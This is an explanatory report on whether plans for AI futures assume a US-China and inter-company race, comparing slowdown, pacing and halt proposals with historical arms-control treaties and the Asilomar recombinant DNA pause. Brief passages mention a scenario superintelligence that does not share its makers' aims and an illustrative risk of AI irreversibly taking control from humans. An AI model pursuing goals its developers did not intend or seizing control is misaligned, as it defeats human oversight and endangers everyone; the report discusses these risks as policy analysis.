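# Why optimistic AI futures still assume a race, and whether alternatives exist

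## What it means for an AI plan to assume a race

A small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some openly aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task. Researchers, company heads and government offices have written many accounts of how the world might get there safely. Each account rests partly on the assumption either that the companies and the two states will keep trying to be first or that they could agree not to.

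The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has published a scenario of each kind. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, has two endings, the happier of which is called "slowdown". As TBPN Digest (2025) retold that ending in *ai 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next*, the US government pools the country's computing power and brings outside overseers into the leading company, which then builds a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. China also has a superintelligence, but it is weaker and does not share its makers' aims. The United States, which has the stronger system, negotiates a deal. In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China restrain one another, nobody wins, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

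Both stories include a slowdown and end well, but the good ending of *AI 2027* requires the United States to be ahead when it negotiates, while the good ending of *AI 2040* requires the two sides to stay roughly level. *AI 2027* was also presented as a forecast, not a recommendation, whereas *AI 2040* recommends a course for governments to take.

### Who competes, and the terms for it

AI companies compete with one another for customers and researchers, among other things, while the United States competes with China. OpenBrain, the fictional company at the centre of *AI 2027*, wants to win "twin arms races", one against China and one against American competitors three to nine months behind it. Estimates of the real gap between the two countries depend on what one measures. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead in raw capability at about four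 to eight months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks a lead of a few months matters less than compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI and the calculations done on them. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China.

A policy that eases the race between companies may not ease the one between countries. For example, a national law that slows every American company equally removes much of their reason to fear each other, but does nothing directly about China.

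A **race** here means competition in which each developer or state goes faster than it otherwise would because it fears another will get there first. For example, a company is racing if it shortens its safety tests because a rival may finish next month. A company that cuts its prices to win customers is competing, but it isn't racing in this sense.

A plan makes the **race assumption** when it takes as a premise that rivals will keep developing AI as fast as they can, whatever anyone proposes. The premise can be easy to miss. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for testing policy, treats global cooperation as one of six critical uncertainties. Yet its key findings include an expectation that global competition led by the United States and China will continue, and in its fastest scenario developers neglect safety "amid race dynamics".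 That expectation may well be right, and it is weaker than the race assumption, since states can compete in trade and still agree to limit AI development. The race assumption matters because planners who are sure that rivals will never slow down have no reason to work out what a mutual slowdown would require.

In a **managed race**, rivals still compete to be first, but under rules on testing, security or release. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has set out a plan of this type. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, but in the same passage he says that developers need to slow down. His earlier idea of a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company's example and market incentives lead others to copy its safety practices,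 has the same tension. Amodei concedes that this method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

An **agreed slowdown** goes further by binding rivals to develop AI more slowly than they could, with some means of checking that they comply. *AI 2040* asks for a "verified slowdown", a phrase Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted when the plan was published. The blog Planned Obsolescence likened the plan to arms control, since each country could take the time it needs without worrying that the other was racing ahead.

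A **halt** stops development above a set level for everyone until a stated condition is met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research until work could go on without the risks the paper describes. People would keep the AI applications they already have. The line between a halt and an agreed slowdown is not sharp, since *AI 2040* also includes a long pause.

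The word **pacing**, which spread in 2026, can apply to all of these. The AI Futures Project defines it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed within a jurisdiction, which might be one country or the world. This definition covers both a law for American companies alone and a treaty with China. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) sees an advantage in pacing over a pause, because society could choose a speed and adjust it, but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

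### Four questions to put to a scenario

Labels are a poor guide here, as the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* shows. The later sections therefore put the same four questions to every scenario and proposal:

1. Does the good outcome need one side to be ahead?
2. Does competition set the pace of development, or does an agreement?
3. Does the plan bind rivals, or only the home side?
4. What happens if a rival breaks the deal?

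These questions are this report's own and not a standard classification in the field. The answers for a single plan can seem to conflict, most often on pace. If the United States slows its own companies by law, for example, the law sets their speed from day to day, but how long the law can last depends on China's progress. The AI Futures Project openly accepts this in its domestic proposals, under which the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It also gives an example, with purely illustrative figures, in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control from humans. Strict domestic rules lower that to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Nobody would choose that level of risk as acceptable, but in the example it is the lowest one country can achieve while it still has to keep its lead.

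The time a plan can provide depends heavily on which countries it binds. The same group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether. That is longer than the American lead alone would suggest, because Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods and would slow down a little with fewer new ones to learn from. The group expects domestic rules to provide a year or so at most, but thinks international agreements could provide years and perhaps decades.

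One concern about breach is how much a party could gain by cheating before anyone noticed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a commentary by a contributor to *AI 2040*, argues that a deal between the United States and China has to be worth keeping even if each expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. The AI Futures Project warns of another danger, that a long agreement could leave behind "dry tinder", large stocks of compute that nobody has been using to advance AI. If the deal then collapsed, the parties could use all of it, and the race that followed might be faster than the one they had escaped. A plan that binds only the home side has no deal to break, so the concern is instead what the rival does with the extra time.

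### Delaying a release and slowing development

Several of the 2026 proposals include waiting periods, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests. Whether a waiting period slows development depends on what it prohibits developers from doing.

Suppose each generation of AI takes 180 days to build and helps build the next. A government now requires a company to wait 90 days before releasing a model to the public. The company still uses each new model to start building its successor at once, so it still finishes a new generation every 180 days. The public gets each one 90 days late, and the delay never grows.

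Now let the wait apply to research instead, so that a finished model may not help to build its successor for 90 days, and suppose that work on the successor cannot begin without it. The cycle stretches from 180 days to 270, and the rate of progress falls by a third. Counting in days from the start of work on the first generation:

| Generation | Built, with no wait | Released, with a 90-day wait before release | Built, with a 90-day wait before research use |
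|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 270 | 180 |
| 2 | 360 | 450 | 450 |
| 5 | 900 | 990 | 1,260 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 1,890 | 2,610 |

If the company released the second generation as soon as it was built, it would reach the public on day 450 under either rule, so an outsider who watched only for that release could not tell the rules apart. By the tenth generation, the research wait has delayed development by 810 days, while the release wait has not delayed it.

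If a generation takes *B* days to build and the research wait is *W* days, the wait reduces the rate of new generations by the fraction *W*/(*B* + *W*). The reduction grows as development speeds up. If AI assistance cut the building time to 60 days, a 90-day research wait would reduce the rate by 60%. The AI Futures Project counts this in favour of its own version of the rule, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. It argues that sceptics who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development can accept the rule, because if they are right it will have little effect.

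The example overstates the delay a waiting period would cause, because real developers would not sit idle for 90 days. They would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, accounted for this by adding a research wait to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In their results, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, just over twice the length of the wait, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. A rule would have the full effect shown in the example only if it also stopped work on the next model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) considers and rejects this option because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate unused while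 training was paused.

Delaying a training run can also achieve less than it seems to. Anthropic disclosed at the end of November 2026 that it had delayed one (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) models a six-week delay of this kind, with the company's other research continuing, and estimates that it would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

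### Why delay is hard to measure

An auditor can check whether a company waited 60 days, but this takes some effort. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a developer could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips, so almost any limit on AI research requires a check on how companies use their compute. An auditor can only estimate how much the wait delayed a given AI, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

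Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when AI would surpass top experts at nearly all intellectual work if there were no pacing. It estimates February 2029 if AI improves slowly at judging whether a good test result reflects real value, and June 2027 if AI improves as fast at this as at other kinds of research judgement. Changing this one assumption moves the estimated date without pacing by 20 months, about five times the delay that Gould and Bostock attribute to a 60-day wait.

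The estimated delay may be more reliable than the predicted date with or without the policy, because the same error enters both runs of the model. But this helps only if the model is right about what causes progress, and researchers disagree about that even for the past year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, credited AI itself with 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also have given them more compute for experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. A rule about which models may do research would act on the main cause if METR is right, but limits on research compute look better if Tadepalli is.

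Estimates of how compute limits would affect AI progress also have a weak point. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of task that an AI can complete, and derives that if compute grows half as fast, so does that length. The derivation assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, which rules out the possibility that AI could improve itself through software alone. The paper calls this assumption contestable.

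The effect of a restriction depends partly on how it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that limiting training compute leads to unusually fast progress later only if two conditions are both met: the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been. A three-year limit that met both conditions might delay AI by only a few months on balance, and nobody could know the length of the delay while the limit was in force.

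Governments choose which limits to accept in agreements with other states, so a government may accept a ceiling above anything it was planning to build. Inspectors would then find it in compliance even though the agreement had not slowed its development.

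## 1922 to 2026: arms agreements and whether they slowed anything

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only slightly more common than wars between states. Very few aimed to slow the development of a technology. Most limited weapons that the parties already had or kept those weapons from other states, and some did little more than let each side know what the other was building. There are few cases in which development itself slowed, and those are the ones that could serve as precedents for developing AI more slowly.

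### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap many of those they had. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty the following February. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, or three-fifths of the American limit, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The five powers initially kept 70 capital ships between them, 22 of them British and 18 American. With a few listed exceptions, none of them could lay down a new one for ten years. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930,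 extended this pause to the end of 1936.

The Washington treaty slowed the development of battleships, at least, as well as limiting their numbers. After the pause, no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, although Britain's *Hood*, already in service, displaced 41,200 tons. In 1937, after the limits had lapsed, Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

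No inspectors checked compliance, but each power had to tell the others when it laid a keel and how large the ship would be. Coe and Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this was enough because shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers would reveal a forbidden one long before it could fight. Small excesses in tonnage were harder to spot, and some Japanese cruisers exceeded their limit, but the British Admiralty thought that only a large excess would matter and that it would easily detect one.

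The same governments tried and failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly, so spies could not tell who was complying. Inspectors could have told, as they had shown in Germany after the First World War, but Britain refused inspection because its military stocks had run dangerously low. If inspectors revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France might stop believing that Britain could protect it from Germany.

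Navies shifted their competition to whatever the treaty left unrestricted. It allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches. In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, Costlow (2022) describes how Japan came to lead the world in heavy cruiser design and intended these ships as substitutes for battleships. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers, and the London treaty did so only in 1930. The 1922 treaty capped the tonnage of aircraft carriers, but it classed all existing carriers as experimental and let navies replace them at any age, so navies could keep improving the type of ship that would make battleships obsolete.

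Japan's agreement in London caused a political crisis in Tokyo. A gunman shot the prime minister who had pushed it through, and opponents of the treaties gradually drove supporters out of the navy's senior posts. Japan gave formal notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and its delegates walked out of the next conference in January 1936. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan now demanded parity, while Britain and the United States refused and believed they could win a race. In the 1920s governments had expected to gain from spending less on warships, but by the mid-1930s they saw building them as a way out of the Depression.

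Historians disagree about how much of the restraint the treaty caused. Costlow argues that the treaty recorded decisions the governments had already made. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume there would be no great war for ten years. The US Congress wanted to balance the budget. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, privately said that his country could never have afforded the fleet it had planned and that he wanted an excuse to drop it.

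This evidence shows that all three governments wanted to build less, but each needed to know that the others would too. Costlow himself quotes Japanese naval officials who expected much more intense competition in shipbuilding if the conference failed, and who accepted a lower ratio to avoid it. All three wanted to save money, and the treaty probably let each rely on the others' restraint. According to the Naval Institute's history, present-day historians generally agree that the treaties improved relations and reduced military spending, though naval officers went on competing in ship design and planning for war.

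Costlow also holds the treaties partly responsible for American weakness in the Pacific in 1941. Congress was reluctant to pay even for ships the treaties allowed, because it expected further agreements to scrap them, and Japan did not show similar restraint. By 1941 Japan's leaders thought they had to attack before American rearmament caught up. The treaties did not require the United States to stay below their limits, so Congress deserves much of the blame. Still, a country that slows more than an agreement requires can lose ground to one that does not.

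### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and had about ten. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous stages of atomic work, beginning with uranium mines, and send inspectors to look for hidden projects. No state would be able to veto punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

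The Soviet Union, which was working hard to build its first bomb, proposed the opposite order, with states banning and destroying nuclear weapons before they settled how to inspect one another. The United States would then have had to disarm without knowing whether anyone was building a bomb in secret. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its programme and open its territory while the United States still had a monopoly. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

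Critics of weak agreements had cited the interwar naval treaties as a reason for strict enforcement, but it was also part of what made the plan unacceptable to Moscow. According to a 1951 CIA report that Coe and Vaynman quote, the United States faced the same difficulty, because more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets.

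The Baruch Plan comes closest, of the cases here, to a proposal to stop two rivals from building superintelligence, because it would have halted a capability that one of them did not yet have. It also shows that such a deal is much harder when one side is ahead, because the side that is behind has the most to gain by cheating. A single secret success would end its disadvantage.

### Keeping the bomb from spreading

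The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers and let them keep their weapons. Every other member had to agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, those members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five powers would negotiate towards disarmament.

In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 1975 there were seven, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has weapons, and India, which had tested a device in 1974. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* counts nine today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. South Africa built six bombs in secret, then dismantled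 them and joined the treaty in 1991.

The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though nobody can say by how many states. The difference between Kennedy's figures and the real ones does not measure its effect, because he was expressing a fear and several countries that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. The treaty made that pressure easier to apply by giving all members the same rule and international inspectors to check compliance.

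Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on the nuclear material that members declared, which made undeclared programmes easier to hide. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, came close to building a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States did not know how far it had got. States later gave inspectors wider powers, and members made the treaty permanent in 1995. But the treaty did not slow the countries that were already ahead. The world's stock of nuclear warheads rose from roughly 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986.

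### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited even the development of biological weapons. Members also promised never to produce or stockpile them, and to destroy any they had. Several countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, already knew how to make them. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted that biological weapons added much for a country that had nuclear ones.

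The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then enlarged its programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, founded in the early 1970s. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on Soviet biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

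A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine plant, so satellites were little help in checking compliance. Negotiators worked on an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. The convention is still in force, and it may well have discouraged states with only a mild interest in these weapons. Of the two superpowers, it slowed only the United States, which had already decided to stop.

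### Missile defences, 1972 to 2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the systems that the United States and the Soviet Union could use to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Each side could have two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, until a 1974 amendment reduced the limit to one site. Both countries had working interceptors by then. The main argument for the treaty was that a country facing better defences would build more missiles to overwhelm them. But *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union in the same negotiation.

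The treaty also prohibited the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, so it restricted future technology more directly than most arms agreements. Each side checked compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Coe and Vaynman cite the wider talks that produced the treaty as one case in which better surveillance made a deal possible without inspectors, after an earlier proposal to freeze nuclear forces had failed.

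Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a side that cheated could have prepared a nationwide defence while its rival stayed exposed. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade one. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived until 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice. American leaders wanted defences against smaller nuclear states and no longer thought the treaty served their interests.

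Later events suggest that the treaty was only one obstacle to missile defence. By 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed, though the treaty would have prohibited the national system they formed. Missile defence had proved expensive and technically difficult. The treaty delayed some tests and deployments but did not stop an offensive race. A companion agreement capped missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and during the 1970s both countries at least doubled their strategic warheads, largely by fitting several to one missile.

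### The test bans of 1963 and 1996

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It reduced radioactive fallout, but more than two-thirds of the world's roughly 2,050 nuclear tests came after it, nearly all of them underground. Hall (2026) points out in *30 years later* that the nuclear powers kept testing underground so they could continue developing new weapons. France and China never signed the treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

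The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), 179 states have ratified it, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have all done so. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China are among those refusing. Even so, the countries that used to test most have stopped. The United States last tested in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Since then only India, Pakistan and North Korea have carried out confirmed tests, about ten in all, the last in 2017.

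The norm against nuclear test explosions is the best case for the claim that weapons development can be restrained without a treaty in force. A country that cannot explode a new warhead design has less reason to trust it. But the countries with the most testing experience gave up less than the others, because they had large records of past tests and could simulate explosions on computers. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45. China and France also insisted on final tests while the test-ban treaty was being negotiated, which suggests that they were willing to stop once they had the data they wanted.

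An international network of sensors can detect most nuclear tests of military value, but it could miss a small explosion in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. China, which has tested less, could gain more from such a test than the United States could. American officials accuse China of testing in secret, and President Trump has accused Russia too; both countries deny it. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives meant to make muffled tests easier to recognise. Late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, so the restraint may not last.

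### From START to the end of New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union each to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. New START, which took effect in 2011, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. The two treaties counted bomber weapons differently, but the reduction was large under any method. Neither treaty limited warheads in storage.

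Unlike the earlier agreements, these gave each side the right to inspect the other's nuclear bases. New START provided for 18 inspections and two data exchanges a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. Neither side would have gained much from a secret breach. Each had enough warheads to retaliate even if the other cheated modestly, and both had planned their new weapons assuming the ceiling would hold.

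The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and the two countries stopped exchanging data. The Federation of American Scientists reports that American assessments still found no large-scale activity above the limits, although Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit slightly in 2024. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, restraint had lasted nearly six years without inspections and about three without data exchanges. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the limits informally.

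The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both sides could now nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers, though it thinks a full build-up is highly unlikely. The United States could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Cost may restrain both sides now that the treaty no longer does. The Public's Radio's *For the first time in decades* puts the cost of current American upgrades at about a trillion dollars over ten years and cites few experts who expect an immediate build-up.

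On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement included no steps towards limits. Trump said China was willing to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, which he said would be hard for him to do.

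START and New START reduced stocks and made each side's forces more predictable, but they did little to slow weapons technology. Both countries kept designing new missiles and submarines throughout.

### The cases compared

| Agreement | What it limited | Did the parties already have it? | How they checked | How long it lasted | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Number, size and guns of battleships; tonnage of carriers | Yes, and larger ships than the new limit | Notices, spies and the press | To the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice | Slowed battleship development; moved competition to cruisers |
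| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous atomic work | Only the United States | International ownership and inspection | Never adopted | None |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests outside the underground | Yes | Sensors and intelligence | Still in force | Less fallout; tests moved underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Number of nuclear states | Five recognised powers | Inspection of nuclear material | Still in force | Probably slowed the spread |
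| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Development and possession | Yes, in several states | No inspections | Still in force | Did not stop the Soviet programme |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile interceptors and some future types of defence | Basic systems only | Satellites | 30 years; United States withdrew | Delayed some defences |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Yes | Global sensor network | Not in force; major powers have refrained | Probably slowed new warhead designs |
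| START, 1991 | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | Yes | Inspections, data and satellites | 1994 to 2009 | Reduced stocks |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | Yes | Inspections, data and satellites | 2011 to 2026; expired | Kept stocks low and predictable |

The Washington treaty and the end of nuclear testing are the strongest examples of slower development. In both cases, the parties limited something they had already built and tested, and they could keep most of the military value they had. The only plan that would have stopped a rival from getting a decisive new weapon never took effect.

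### Whether treaties cause restraint

Some scholars and officials hold that arms agreements merely reflect what powerful states already want to do. Britain's naval budget before 1922 and Nixon's decision of 1969 fit this view. Costlow extends it to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. He argues that the American position had barely changed since 1983, but Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow.

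Vaynman explains the same treaty differently. She argues that political change at home makes a state's rivals less sure what it will do next. A government that was certain its enemy would cheat starts to think it might not, which makes a deal worth trying, but only with inspections strong enough to protect the government if the enemy does cheat. On this view the treaty made a difference, since neither side would have taken the risk without it. It also means that states can reach agreements when relations look poor, and that the lack of a deal in one year is weak evidence about the next.

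The two explanations are partly compatible. A treaty cannot make governments want restraint, but it can let those that already want it act without fear of falling behind. Their willingness therefore doesn't show that the treaty did nothing. Before 1922, three governments wanted smaller naval budgets, but all three were still building or planning battleships.

### What the lasting agreements had in common

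The agreements that held between rivals usually limited things that the other side could see in time to respond. Coe and Vaynman express this as a mathematical condition. Leaving aside how much states discount the future, rivals can sustain a deal without inspectors when

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the rival can offer for keeping the deal, *G* is what the cheat gains by becoming armed, and *k* is the cost of trying to arm. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

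Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret project has a one in five chance of success in each period, the rival must be able to detect it about 88% of the time. If the chance is one in twenty, about 11% is enough. Slow weapons are therefore much easier to limit than fast ones, even when the prize for cheating is the same. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so the naval powers could rely on spies.

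When spies and satellites are not enough to verify compliance, an arms deal needs inspectors, who may learn things that would help their side in a war. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. One of their examples is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections because the CIA had used inspection teams in its attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

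The failures mostly fit this account. Biological weapons were easy to hide, and the convention had no inspectors. The Baruch Plan would have let inspectors go anywhere in the Soviet Union, which relied partly on secrecy to survive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to explain this way, since nuclear technology has many civilian uses, but weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to make and which inspectors can measure. Most members also did not much want a bomb as long as their neighbours did not get one.

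Agreements ended even when compliance could be checked well. The Washington treaty, the ABM Treaty and New START all ended openly, by notice or expiry, after at least one party had stopped finding the terms worthwhile. Japan no longer accepted a smaller fleet, the United States wanted missile defences, and by 2026 American officials objected to a treaty that left out China's growing arsenal. To last, an agreement therefore has to remain better than a race for every party whose participation matters, including parties that grow stronger while it is in force. The naval treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal and the ABM Treaty six months', which gave the other parties some time to prepare.

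Parties also need to respond when they find a breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States tends to overlook violations to protect negotiations, and keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Krasnoyarsk radar is a partial counterexample, since the Soviet Union agreed to take it down after years of American complaints. But the radar was a huge building that both sides could point to, and a suspected breach at a laboratory would have been much easier to dispute.

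### What can be counted in AI

Computing hardware resembles battleships in that inspectors could count much of it. A few factories make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre needs a conspicuous building and a great deal of electricity. It is harder to see what the chips are doing, because the same machines can serve ordinary customers or train a forbidden model. Aircraft factories posed the same problem in the 1920s. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states, which may want to limit a military technology but do not want to lose its valuable civilian uses.

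Checking what the chips do could also reveal commercial secrets or military work, as inspections of bases and laboratories did. Better algorithms and copies of a trained model are also harder to spot than ships, because they don't need a dockyard. If a covert AI project could succeed in months, where a battleship took years, its rivals would need a much better chance of detecting it each month than the British Admiralty needed.

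## 1974 to 2026: restraint in civilian science and technology

Scientists, regulators and voters have also slowed technologies, often without a treaty. Their restraint is useful evidence about AI only if somebody gave up something worth having. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts, collects cases where that may have happened. It defines them as situations in which someone might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology, but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A case can fail this test because the reward was small, the reward would have gone to somebody else, or the developer would have suffered the harm too. Holding back then requires little sacrifice or serves the developer's own interest.

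### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned to warn him that the virus's genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg put the work on hold.

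Berg's laboratory lost a discovery by stopping alone. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how his student Janet Mertz found an easy way to join DNA in 1972. She might have been the first person to clone a gene, which means getting bacteria to copy it, but she sterilised her samples because of the possible danger. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer cloned a gene in March 1973, working with bacterial genes instead of the tumour virus that Berg's laboratory used.

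Their result alarmed other biologists, who asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The following July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer et al., 1974) called on scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself, for example inside bacteria. The eleven signatories, who included Cohen, had almost no data and called the risk "potential rather than demonstrated".

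The pause lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work should resume with safeguards. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that only four or five people voted against the final statement, but they included Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the call for a pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) still ruled out cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that might make something harmful.

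Berg and Singer recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists universally observed the pause, but Berg and Singer could only have known about work done in the open. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar while their government was building up its secret biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) marked the fiftieth anniversary of both the meeting and the convention.

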